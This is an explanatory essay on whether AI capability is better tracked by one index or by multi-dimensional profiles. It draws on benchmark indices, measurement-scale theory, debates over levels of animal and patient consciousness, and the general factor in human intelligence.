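# One capability scale or many-sided profiles: how to track AI progress

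## Scales, profiles and what each is used for

Organisations that track AI progress test models and usually report the results in one of two forms. Some publish a single number for each model, so that anyone can rank the models and draw a trend through them. Others publish a separate score for each kind of ability, so that readers can see where a model is strong and where it is weak. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether one number can sum up human intelligence, and there is a similar argument about whether one level can sum up how conscious a patient or an animal is. With AI, the choice also matters in practice, because people use these reports to forecast when a model will become dangerous.

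### Three models and three benchmarks

A very small case contains most of the difficulty. The scores below are invented, and each is the percentage of tasks a model gets right.

| Model | Coding | Science questions | Visual puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 70 | 45 | 65 |
| Birch | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Cedar | 55 | 35 | 90 | 60 |

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers give to many models. If testers give a model three benchmarks, covering coding, science questions and visual puzzles, the three separate scores are its *capability profile*. Their average is a crude *capability scale*, a single number for each model that is meant to convey how capable it is in general.

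Ash scores higher than Birch on all three benchmarks, so Ash's profile *dominates* Birch's. (One profile dominates another when it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.) The two are easy to rank because any weighted average of the benchmarks puts Ash above Birch, as long as no weight is negative. Someone who cares only about puzzles and someone who cares only about coding will both rank Ash higher.

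Ash and Cedar are harder to rank. Ash is better at coding and science, and Cedar is better at puzzles. With equal weights, Ash leads by 65 to 60, but if puzzles count twice, Cedar leads by 67.5 to 60. The scores provide no basis for choosing between these weightings. Birch and Cedar are also hard to rank, because Birch scores higher on two of the three benchmarks but Cedar's average is ten points higher.

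Dominance therefore gives only a *partial order*, a ranking in which only some pairs can be compared. Here it ranks one pair out of three. The average gives a *total order*, in which every pair can be compared, but how it ranks the other two pairs depends on the weights people chose.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two OpenAI models on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten and higher in seven. This is dominance, so no choice of weights could reverse the ranking. The sharpest splits are between people and machines. As the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as the ARC-AGI benchmark and close to guessing on hard science questions such as GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single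 index cannot rank people above these models on puzzles and below them on science questions. Before fitting people and models on one scale, the Lab removed eight benchmarks that humans find easy.

The Lab also ranked the human groups against each other, but only in a partial order. It assumed that an expert in a field is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and that a committee is at least as good as any of its members. It did not rank a top performer against a committee of experts, since neither is obviously better.

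### When scores move together

How often two models split the benchmarks, with each winning some, depends on how closely the benchmarks are related. If they were unrelated, each model would be equally likely to win any given benchmark, and the chance that one of them wins all *k* would be 2 × (1/2)^*k*. That is one in four for three benchmarks and one in 512 for ten, so a ten-part profile would rank almost no pairs of models.

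Real scores correlate, so they don't behave like that. *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from +1, when they rise and fall together perfectly, through 0, when one score doesn't help predict whether the other is high or low, to −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises. In the invented table, coding and science correlate almost perfectly, whereas coding and puzzles correlate at about −0.58. Three models would be too few for either figure to mean much. If every benchmark put all models in the same order, every pair of models would be comparable and a single scale would preserve the whole ranking.

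A *latent variable* is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from a pattern of scores. Mathematical ability is an example. Students who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and people explain this by saying that they are good at mathematics, although nobody has observed that ability apart from such performances. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes one of the best-known capability scales, likens its score to an IQ test, designed to capture a broad underlying capability rather than performance on specific skills. Correlation alone does not settle whether a latent variable causes the scores or is only a convenient summary of them.

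A high correlation between two rankings also leaves room for them to disagree about which models lead. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compares two single-number rankings of 603 model configurations (models run at particular settings). One ranking uses the paper's own statistical estimate of ability, and the other uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. The ranks correlate at 0.97. Kendall's tau, a stricter statistic that compares the rankings pair by pair, is 0.862, which implies that they order about 7% of pairs differently, ties aside. Some of these pairs are at the very top, where Muse Spark 1.3 at its maximum setting is third on the paper's estimate and sixth on the index, while Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort is sixth on the estimate and third on the index. Such differences hardly matter for following the field from its weakest models to its strongest, but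 they do matter for saying which model leads. The evidence at the top is also thin, since each of the eight highest configurations on the paper's estimate had scores on only six of the fourteen benchmarks.

### What the numbers permit

Even when a single number gets the order right, it may not support the arithmetic people do with it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of this problem in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. People have measured temperature, for example, on more than one kind of scale.

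An *ordinal scale* gives only the order of things. Someone without a thermometer could dip a hand into four baths and number them from 1, the coldest, to 4, the hottest. The numbers 1, 2, 10 and 50 would serve just as well, because the gaps between them carry no information. On an *interval scale*, such as Celsius, a one-unit gap means the same amount everywhere, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. The two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios mean nothing on either scale, because zero is set by convention. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, which have a different ratio. The Kelvin scale is a *ratio scale* because it starts from absolute zero, and on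 it the two objects are at 333 and 303, a difference of about a tenth.

Benchmark percentages form a ratio scale as counts of tasks, since twice the score means twice as many correct answers. It is much less certain that they form one as measures of ability, because the tasks that take a model from 45% to 50% may be far easier than those that take it from 90% to 95%. This affects even the simple average. If the three benchmarks are treated as only ordinal and each score in the table is replaced by its rank, Ash comes first, first and second; Birch second, second and third; and Cedar third, third and first. Ash is still ahead of Birch, but Birch's and Cedar's ranks both add up to seven, so Cedar's ten-point lead over Birch disappears. That lead depended on treating Cedar's 50-point advantage on puzzles as ten times the size of Birch's five-point advantage on coding.

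Stevens wrote that averages of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, but that they often lead to fruitful results and banning them would probably do no good. He described intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, which is also a fair description of most attempts to put AI models on a scale.

### The instruments and their users

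The AI progress reports that people quote come from a few instruments. A fitted index uses statistical estimation to combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI builds one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 41 benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes human experts. METR, an AI-testing organisation, publishes these figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it measures new models.

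Other instruments start from the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed AGI levels, which class a system by how well it performs compared with people and over how wide a range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues devised an AGI score, a percentage that weights ten areas of cognition equally, with 100% meaning AGI. Ability profiles do not combine results into a total. The one proposed by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would compare a system with a sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties.

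These instruments suit different purposes. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader asked when to use the index and when to use time horizons to predict an AI takeoff, a rapid acceleration of progress. The reply was that the index covers a wider range of skills but is an abstract number, with no value that corresponds to AGI and, at that time, no human baseline. A time horizon has a concrete meaning but covers fewer skills, mostly software work.

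Forecasters can use a single number to plot a trend line, which needs one quantity on its vertical axis. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses Claude Mythos Preview using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If the trend breaks at the release of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, which is 1.86 times as fast. That ratio is meaningful only on an interval scale, where every point represents the same amount of progress. If a point near the top represents less progress than a point further down, part of the acceleration is an artifact of the scale.

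Developers use both kinds of evidence, sometimes in the same document. Anthropic sets separate risk thresholds for different dangers, each marking a level of capability that calls for added safeguards. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It relied on something like a scale and assumed that the model could, because it was generally more capable than earlier models that had received the same cautious treatment. For novel weapons, Anthropic relied on something like a profile and decided that the model fell short of the threshold, citing particular weaknesses that included poor strategic judgement and few original ideas.

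Lawmakers need criteria they can write into rules. Morris and colleagues hoped that shared definitions would help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria, and Burnell and colleagues say that the lack of good measurement makes it hard for policymakers to govern AI effectively. Both proposals come from Google DeepMind, so they give a developer's view of what lawmakers need. The measurement problem may well be growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

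### What could go missing

What does each form of report lose, and does the loss matter for forecasting danger?

A single number hides how a model's abilities vary. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable within its domain. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (October 2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, but readers cannot tell from that score alone whether the two models fail at the same things. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, but none of the gain came from long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero.

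A profile keeps facts that a single scale loses, but it leaves some pairs of models unranked and gives a forecaster several trends to extend instead of one. It also has less evidence for each ability. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab built a profile of four abilities with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, about six for each test-taker. The lab reports that repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after it added assumptions about how humans and successive models rank.

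How much this matters depends on which abilities a given danger requires. If a model becomes dangerous once it scores 85 on the visual puzzles, whatever else it can do, then Cedar is already dangerous, but a forecaster who tracks the average will be watching Ash. If the danger instead requires at least 60 on both coding and science, only Ash qualifies, and the average picks out the right model. Morris and colleagues worry about the order in which abilities develop, and give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. If abilities rise closely together, cases like Cedar should be rare and one number may forecast most thresholds tolerably well, but a forecast from the general trend will come too late if the harmful abilities can develop sooner than the rest.

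## The argument from consciousness science against a single level

Over the past decade, several philosophers and scientists have argued that researchers should describe the consciousness of a patient or a species by a profile rather than a single level. They object to ranking brain-injured patients by how conscious they are, as doctors do, and to ranking animals in the same way, with humans at the top and insects near the bottom. Part of their argument depends on peculiarities of consciousness. The rest would apply to anything that people judge by several abilities at once, including AI capability.

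### Patients on a ladder

*Conscious* here means phenomenally conscious. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, so that an injury hurts and a sunset looks some way to it. Researchers distinguish local states of consciousness from global ones. A local state is a particular experience, such as a toothache or the sight of a red car. A *global state* is a person's overall condition, such as being wide awake, dreaming or sedated, and it affects which experiences the person can have and what they can do with them.

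Doctors rank the global states of consciousness that can follow a severe brain injury. Coma is the lowest. Above it is the vegetative state, in which a patient opens her eyes and has periods of sleep and waking but shows no sign of awareness. In a minimally conscious state she shows some signs, though not reliably, such as following a moving object with her eyes or squeezing a hand when asked. Doctors say that she has emerged from this state once she can consistently communicate or use everyday objects, and ordinary alert wakefulness comes above that. Researchers often place sleep and anaesthesia between coma and wakefulness, so that every global state has a position on a single scale.

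In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?*, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016), two philosophers and a neuroscientist, argued against ranking conscious states on a single scale. They raised two objections, one more serious than the other.

One objection, which can be called the point-of-view objection, is that consciousness doesn't come in degrees. To be conscious is to have a subjective point of view, and a creature either has one or lacks one. A person in a busy street may be aware of more things than a person in a dark room, and may see them more sharply, but she doesn't have more of a point of view. If that is right, a patient high on the ladder may be conscious of more than a patient low on it, but cannot be more conscious.

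The ordering objection concerns a ladder's requirement that, for any two global states, one is higher or they are level. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen thought that some pairs have no determinate order, such as REM sleep and light sedation. In REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams, a dreamer may see elaborate scenes and feel strong emotions, but has almost no contact with the room around him and little control over what he attends to. A lightly sedated patient can hear a question and answer it, but her thinking is slow and she may remember little afterwards. It is hard to see what would make either of them more conscious than the other, and a better brain scanner wouldn't help, because the difficulty isn't a lack of data.

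If the point-of-view objection succeeded, nothing could be more conscious than anything else, so there would be no ranking. The ordering objection is weaker because it would rule out only a total order. It is consistent with a partial order, in which some states are higher than others but some pairs remain unranked.

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen proposed replacing the ladder with several dimensions and describing each global state by its position on them. Some dimensions would concern what a person can experience, and others how far the person can use those experiences in reasoning, memory and action. The researchers compared consciousness to national economies and to intelligence, which people also like to sum up in one number. One country may have higher output per person than another but also more unemployment and debt, so nobody can say which economy is doing better without first deciding what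 counts. Intelligence also has many sides, but the comparison gives some support to a single score, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

### From patients to species

Doctors made the single scale of consciousness for humans, who have similar brains. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argued that such a scale would work less well across the animal kingdom, where they expected more variation and more kinds of it. In their view, asking whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense".

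They proposed five dimensions. *Perceptual richness* is how much detail an animal consciously perceives, and they insist on measuring it separately for each sense. *Evaluative richness* concerns experiences that feel good or bad. It covers how many things an animal takes into account at once and how small a difference it responds to. *Unity* is the extent to which everything an animal experiences at one moment belongs to a single perspective. *Temporality* is how well experience is joined up over time, from seeing leaves move in the wind to recalling a past event or imagining a future one. *Selfhood* is an animal's awareness of itself as distinct from the world outside.

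Experiments can give some indirect evidence about each of these dimensions. In one that bears on evaluative richness, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber. The experimenters varied the sweetness and the temperature. Other things being equal, the rats put up with more cold for a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh very different goods and bads in a common currency. It is less clear whether they consciously feel the weighing. To make the trade, a rat has to combine taste with temperature, and researchers have often linked combining the senses to consciousness, but it may be possible without consciousness. Experiments on iguanas and hermit crabs gave similar results. As Birch and colleagues point out, nobody has yet compared how sophisticated these trade-offs are in different species, so the experiments are some evidence that an animal has evaluative richness,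 but they don't show how much.

To test for unity, researchers train an animal to respond to something it sees with one eye, then show the same thing to the other eye. Pigeons are good subjects because birds have no counterpart of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's cortex. Each of a pigeon's eyes has a lower frontal region of vision, which guides pecking, and another region covering the upper front and the side. Learning transfers between the pecking regions of the two eyes, but in nearly all pigeons it doesn't seem to transfer between the other two regions. A few individuals are exceptions, and nobody knows why. A pigeon's vision is therefore unified in one region and apparently not in the other. A single score for unity would average over this difference, so even one dimension of a profile can hide variation in the way a single overall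 scale does.

A species' *consciousness profile* is its position on all the dimensions together. Birch and colleagues drew illustrative profiles for elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods such as octopuses, using axes that run from 0 to 5, with separate axes for sight and touch. They described these profiles as conjectures and said that it was not yet possible to measure all five dimensions numerically. Their clearest example of two profiles crossing is that elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed experiences of sight.

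Birch and colleagues' main objection to a single scale is that it would neglect important dimensions of variation, but this is true of every summary. A scale has a more serious problem if profiles cross often, because it then has to rank pairs that the evidence leaves unordered. Birch and colleagues give a few solid examples of crossing, such as elephants and humans, but frequent crossing is otherwise a reasonable expectation rather than a finding. The five dimensions have to be conceptually distinct, but they may turn out to correlate. For example, animals with a richer sense of time may also tend to have a stronger sense of self. Birch and colleagues say that such a finding would be interesting and no problem for their approach, but it would also make species easier to rank.

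### Who chooses the dimensions?

In *Profiles of animal consciousness*, Dung and Newen (2023) raised the number of dimensions to ten. They kept perceptual and evaluative richness, and added evaluative intensity, which is how strongly an experience feels good or bad. They divided unity into the unity of the experienced world and the unity of the self, each of which an animal can have at a single moment and across time. Two further dimensions are the sense of controlling one's own actions and the sense that one's body is one's own. The last three are reasoning, learning and abstraction, whose complex forms they think consciousness makes possible.

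They then read the published experiments and filled in the profile for two groups of animals, scoring each row 0 (absent), 1 (weak), 2 (moderate) or 3 (strong). The table has twelve rows because each kind of unity gets two scores.

| Dimension | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative intensity | 0 | 0 |
| Unity of the world, at a moment | 3 | 2 |
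| Unity of the world, across time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the self, at a moment | 3 | 0 |
| Unity of the self, across time | 3 | 2 |
| Sense of agency | 3 | 2 |
| Sense of body ownership | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| Learning | 3 | 2 |
| Abstraction | 3 | 3 |

Primates score higher than rodents on seven rows and the same on the other five, so their profile dominates the rodents'. Dung and Newen reject a single hierarchy of consciousness, but they accept that, if the result holds up, primates have a higher level of consciousness than rodents in a meaningful sense. They suggest sorting profiles into families. If one profile lies inside another, the two may be weaker and stronger versions of the same kind of consciousness, whereas profiles that cross belong to different families. They leave open whether all animals belong to roughly one family or to many, a question to be settled by scoring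 more species.

The result is fragile. Zero is the default score, so an animal gets a zero both when experiments show that it lacks an ability and when nobody has done the experiments. Every species gets a zero for intensity because nobody can yet compare intensity between species. Rodents get a zero for the unity of the self because they have not passed the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise a mark on its own body, and because Dung and Newen knew of no studies on rodents' awareness of their bodies. The primates' scores pool many species, only some of which pass the mirror test, and Dung and Newen warn that pooling can credit a group with a combination of abilities that no single species in it has.

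The coarse scoring also matters, because ties make dominance easier. Every group scores zero on intensity. If the other eleven scores for each group were drawn at random from 0, 1, 2 and 3, one group would dominate the other about 1.1% of the time. With scores fine enough never to tie, the figure would be about 0.1%. Both figures are small, so chance is a poor explanation of the primates' lead. Either the dimensions rise together, or scientists have studied primates more thoroughly on most of them.

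A deeper problem is that the comparison depends on how the ten dimensions were chosen. Dung and Newen started from human consciousness because they consider it the best-understood case, and each dimension corresponds to a feature of human experience or of the thinking that goes with it. Humans accordingly score high on all of them. Dung and Newen give an example of how a different choice could change the result. Someone comparing only humans and dogs could split perceptual richness into five dimensions, one for each sense, and dogs would then plausibly score higher on smell. Humans could therefore score at least as high as dogs on every dimension when perception is counted as one, but not when it is split into five, even though the abilities of both species are the same.

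Splitting a dimension into parts can make two ranked profiles cross, but it can't rank two profiles that already cross, as long as the score for the whole goes up when the scores for the parts do. Critics of single scales can therefore always find more crossings by dividing dimensions more finely, and defenders can remove crossings by merging dimensions. Birch and colleagues, who separate the senses from the start, concede that no number of dimensions would capture every interesting difference.

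Dung and Newen accept that the right level of detail depends on the comparison, finer for similar species and coarser for very different ones. Kaufmann (2024), in *All animals are conscious in their own way*, counts this adaptability among the strengths of their approach. It is a strength for exploratory research, and when Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced the work, Newen claimed only that comparing behaviour in ten dimensions was the best approach available "for the time being". But the adaptability also means that a statement such as "primates have a higher level of consciousness than rodents" is incomplete without the dimensions it refers to and the reasons for choosing them.

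### Lee's reply

Lee (2023) gave the most direct answer to the critics in *Degrees of Consciousness*, published in the philosophy journal *Noûs*. He argued that the best-known objections to degrees of consciousness fail. His reply to the argument from many dimensions starts from size.

Size has several dimensions. A suitcase that measures 70 by 50 by 30 centimetres is longer, wider and deeper than a shoebox, so it is plainly bigger. A plank two metres long, 15 centimetres wide and 3 thick is longer than the suitcase but narrower and thinner. The suitcase ranks first by volume and the plank by length, and the meaning of "bigger" doesn't settle which measure to use. Size still comes in degrees, and the suitcase is still bigger than the shoebox. A property comes in degrees if some things have more of it than others, which requires only a partial order. So even if the dimensions of consciousness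 are real and some profiles cross, some things could still be more conscious than others.

Lee also distinguishes between things that vary in many ways and a property that varies in many ways. Mountains differ in height, steepness, rock and snow cover, but height itself still has only one dimension, and any two mountains can be compared on it. Similarly, the many differences between conscious creatures don't show that consciousness itself has many dimensions. An elephant's sense of smell may make its experience different from a human's without making the elephant more or less conscious. To show that smell is a dimension of *how conscious* a creature is, the critics would have to do more than point to the variety of animal life.

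Lee thinks the correct theory of consciousness determines which differences count, and that most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees. Integrated information theory, for instance, measures how conscious a system is by a quantity called phi. If that theory were true, all creatures would fall on a single scale, however varied they were. A theory on which consciousness had several components would give a partial order at best. Lee's conclusion therefore depends on the theory, and researchers are far from agreeing on one.

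The point-of-view objection needs a separate answer because it denies that "more conscious" means anything. Some philosophers think the phrase is as confused as calling 7 more prime than 5. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, reply that "conscious" is a minimal-standard adjective, which applies to anything that has any amount of the relevant property. "Wet" is another, since any water at all makes a towel wet, yet one wet towel can be wetter than another. Likewise, there might be a sharp line between creatures that have a point of view and creatures that don't, while some of those that have one are more conscious than others. This removes the contradiction that the objection relied on, but it doesn't prove that consciousness has degrees, since facts about an adjective can't settle that.

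Lee and the ordering objection can both be right. Lee defends degrees of consciousness, which require only a partial order, while the objection was aimed at a ladder, which needs a total order. A wide-awake person may be more conscious than a patient in a minimally conscious state, even if REM sleep and light sedation cannot be ranked against each other. Lee's comparison with size does not justify using a single number. Someone who wants to put every patient or every species on one scale still has to show either that profiles rarely cross or that consciousness has only one dimension.

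### What carries over to AI capability

The point-of-view objection does not work against a capability scale, because capability is not all-or-nothing in the way that having a point of view is supposed to be. A model that solves 80% of a set of coding tasks is better at those tasks than one that solves 60%, and a model that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, is more capable on any reasonable use of the word.

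Lee's distinction between things and properties also applies to AI models, but it gives less support to a single scale here. Models differ in price, speed and tone, none of which is a capability, and adding politeness to a capability profile would create crossings that had nothing to do with capability. But skill at coding, science or visual puzzles is part of what people mean when they call a model capable. If Ash codes better than Cedar and Cedar solves puzzles better than Ash, the crossing is in capability itself, and nobody can dismiss it by appealing to some purer sense of capability in which the two models can still be compared.

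Someone could resist this argument by holding that general capability is one thing and the separate abilities are its effects, much as a fever and a rash may be effects of one infection. General capability would then have a single dimension, and a model's odd strengths and weaknesses would be facts about the model, not about how capable it is in general. This is a substantial claim about causes, and it needs its own evidence.

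Choosing dimensions is as hard for AI capability as it is for animal consciousness. Coding can be one dimension, or it can be split into writing new programs, finding faults and designing large systems, and each split creates another chance for two models to each beat the other on some dimension. If every task counted as a dimension, a strong model would not dominate a weak one that solved a single task the strong model failed. Proposals for AI profiles also tend to begin with a list of human mental faculties, as Dung and Newen began with human experience, and that list would omit any ability that humans lack or never thought to name. The choice is easier for AI in one respect, because people usually track capability for a purpose, and they can use that purpose to decide which dimensions matter.

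Dung and Newen warn against applying their framework directly to machines. When an animal passes a test that humans pass by being conscious, shared biology and evolutionary history make it more likely that the animal passes it the same way. A machine has neither, and may pass for different reasons. When measuring capability, the reason often doesn't matter, because a model that can write a working computer virus can do so whatever the explanation. The reason does matter when someone uses a score on one test to predict performance at something else. A person who passes a medical exam probably has many other skills that doctors need, but that expectation comes from experience with people, and a model that gets the same mark may not have those skills.

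The ordering objection carries over too, but only as far as profiles cross. It is possible to calculate roughly how often that happens.

### How often profiles cross

When the dimensions are unrelated, adding more of them makes it less likely that one of two random profiles scores higher than the other on every dimension. For *k* dimensions the chance is 2^(1−*k*), which is 50% for two and about 0.2% for ten.

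Now let there be only two dimensions, and let them correlate. Assume that scores on both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, and that the correlation between them is ρ (the Greek letter rho). The chance that one of two random profiles dominates the other is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

with the angle in radians. To see why correlation helps, plot each pair of models as a point, with the difference on one dimension along the horizontal axis and the difference on the other up the vertical. Without correlation the points form a round cloud, and half of them fall in the two quarters of the plot where the signs agree. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal that runs through those two quarters, and more of the points land there. At ρ = 0 the formula gives one half, the figure for two unrelated dimensions. At ρ = 1 it gives certainty. At ρ = 0.7, arcsin(ρ) is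 about 0.775, and the chance of dominance is 0.5 + 0.247, or about 75%.

Most profiles have more than two dimensions. The next table extends the calculation to three and ten dimensions, again with normal distributions and with every pair of dimensions equally correlated.

| Correlation | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 18% |
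| 0.7 | 75% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 78% | 61% |

With ten dimensions, increasing the correlation between them from zero to 0.7 raises the share of pairs that can be ranked from one in 512 to about one in three. Most psychologists would call 0.7 a strong correlation, but it still leaves about two pairs in three that can't be ranked, and even at 0.9 nearly two in five can't be. A high correlation between abilities is therefore a weaker defence of a single scale than it sounds, unless the profile has very few dimensions.

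The choice between a single level and a profile thus depends largely on how strongly the dimensions correlate, in animals as well as in AI models. Settling the dispute requires measuring those correlations. Arguing that consciousness or capability has many dimensions is not enough, since they might rise together, and neither is replying that size has many dimensions too. Psychologists have measured such correlations in human mental tests for more than a century, and researchers have begun to do so for AI benchmarks.

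Measured scores contain errors, so a small reversal on one dimension may be noise, and two profiles that seem to cross may not. More importantly, the table describes pairs drawn at random from the whole field, while people usually want to compare close rivals. A random pair will often consist of an old, weak model and a recent, strong one, where dominance is most likely and a scale least necessary. If two models have the same average score, neither can dominate the other, because a model that was ahead on at least one dimension and behind on none would have the higher average. Unless their profiles are identical, they must cross, however strongly the abilities correlate.

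## What a general factor explains in human intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Somebody with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be quick at arithmetic and good at picturing how a shape would look from behind. Psychologists call this the *positive manifold*, meaning that scores on different tests all correlate positively. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single *general factor*, or g, affects performance on every test. He thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Psychologists still agree that the pattern exists but disagree about what explains it.

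### The one-factor model

Spearman's model divides a person's score on any test, *j*, into two parts:

score on test *j* = loading of test *j* × g + specific part of test *j*

The *loading* is how strongly the test depends on g. The specific part covers everything else that affects the score, such as skills that only this test needs and luck on the day. The model assumes that the specific parts of different tests are unrelated, so g is the only reason the scores correlate. If g and every score are put on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and g accounts for a share of each test's variance equal to the square of that test's loading.

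Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, arithmetic 0.7, memory for digits 0.6 and mental rotation 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7), and memory and rotation at 0.30. The model can be wrong because it has to produce all six correlations between the tests from only four loadings. One way to check it is to split the tests into two pairs and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. The three possible splits should all give the same product. Here they give 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, all equal to 0.168. If the products differ by more than chance allows, one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

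One factor usually can't explain all the correlations in a large set of real tests. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict, because both depend on verbal skill. Psychologists therefore add a group factor for each cluster of similar tests and put g above them to account for the correlations between clusters. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is the most widely accepted of these hierarchies.

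In the invented example, g accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary but only 25% in mental rotation, and for 43.5% on average. In real sets of tests, the average is usually about 40 to 50%. This makes g by far the largest factor the tests share, but about half of the variation in a typical test comes from something else. Knowing a person's g exactly would reduce the typical error in guessing their mental rotation score by only about 13%.

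General scores are also useful outside the testing room. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, note that some researchers value g because it predicts success in education and at work, whatever it is. Even a single test can predict quite different skills. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, report that a German reasoning test made up entirely of geometric figures correlates at between 0.65 and 0.69 with pupils' scores in listening, spelling, reading and writing.

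### A cause or a summary

A score can predict such things without causing them. If someone reads twenty thermometers in different rooms every day, the readings will correlate because temperature determines them all. Psychologists call a latent variable of this kind *reflective*, because the measurements reflect it. An economic index is instead *formative*, because the measurements form it. It summarises how well many companies are doing, but a rise in the index doesn't make a company prosper.

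The reflective and formative interpretations differ on what should happen to a person's test scores when her g rises. If g is reflective, anything that raises it should raise all her scores in proportion to their loadings. Similarly, warmer weather raises the reading on every thermometer, whereas a match held under one thermometer raises only that reading. If g is formative, better arithmetic will raise her g a little because arithmetic is part of the total, but her vocabulary may not change.

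Spearman's followers have proposed several explanations of g, including mental processing speed, working memory capacity, brain size and the efficiency of brain cells. All of these seem to matter for intelligence, but psychologists have not agreed on any of them as the single cause (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, 2006). Factor analysis, the statistical method that estimates the loadings, can't identify the cause, because something other than g might produce the same correlations.

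### Correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, showed in 1916 how this could happen. Suppose that the mind has 100 small processes, and that a person's strength in one is unrelated to her strength in any other. Each test uses 60 of the processes, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of her strengths in those 60. A process used by one test has a 60% chance of being used by another, so two tests share 36 processes on average. If each process contributes one unit of variance, each test has a variance of 60, two tests that share 36 processes have a covariance of 36, and their correlation is 36/60, or 0.6.

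Nearly all pairs of tests share between 31 and 41 processes, which gives correlations between about 0.52 and 0.68. Two tests that each use 60 of the 100 processes must share at least 20, so no pair can have a negative correlation. A psychologist who analysed the scores would find a strong general factor, even though the simulated mind consists of a hundred unrelated processes and has no general ability.

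Thomson's model gives the same formula as Spearman's. If one test uses a share *p* of the mind's processes and another uses a share *q*, their expected correlation is √*p* × √*q*, which is what Spearman's model predicts for tests with loadings of √*p* and √*q*. In Thomson's model, the loading measures how much of the mind a test uses, so a test that uses 60% of the processes has a loading of about 0.77. The positive manifold is then a property of the tests, and it would disappear if psychologists could build tests that used one process each.

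Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of g, raised several objections to Thomson's sampling theory. It predicts that complicated tests will have the highest g loadings, but some very narrow tests have high loadings too. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards must share most of their processes, yet the two tests correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is odd if most abilities share most of their processes. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) question how robust these findings are. They also think sampling must be at least part of the explanation, since it seems impossible to make a test that measures only one thing.

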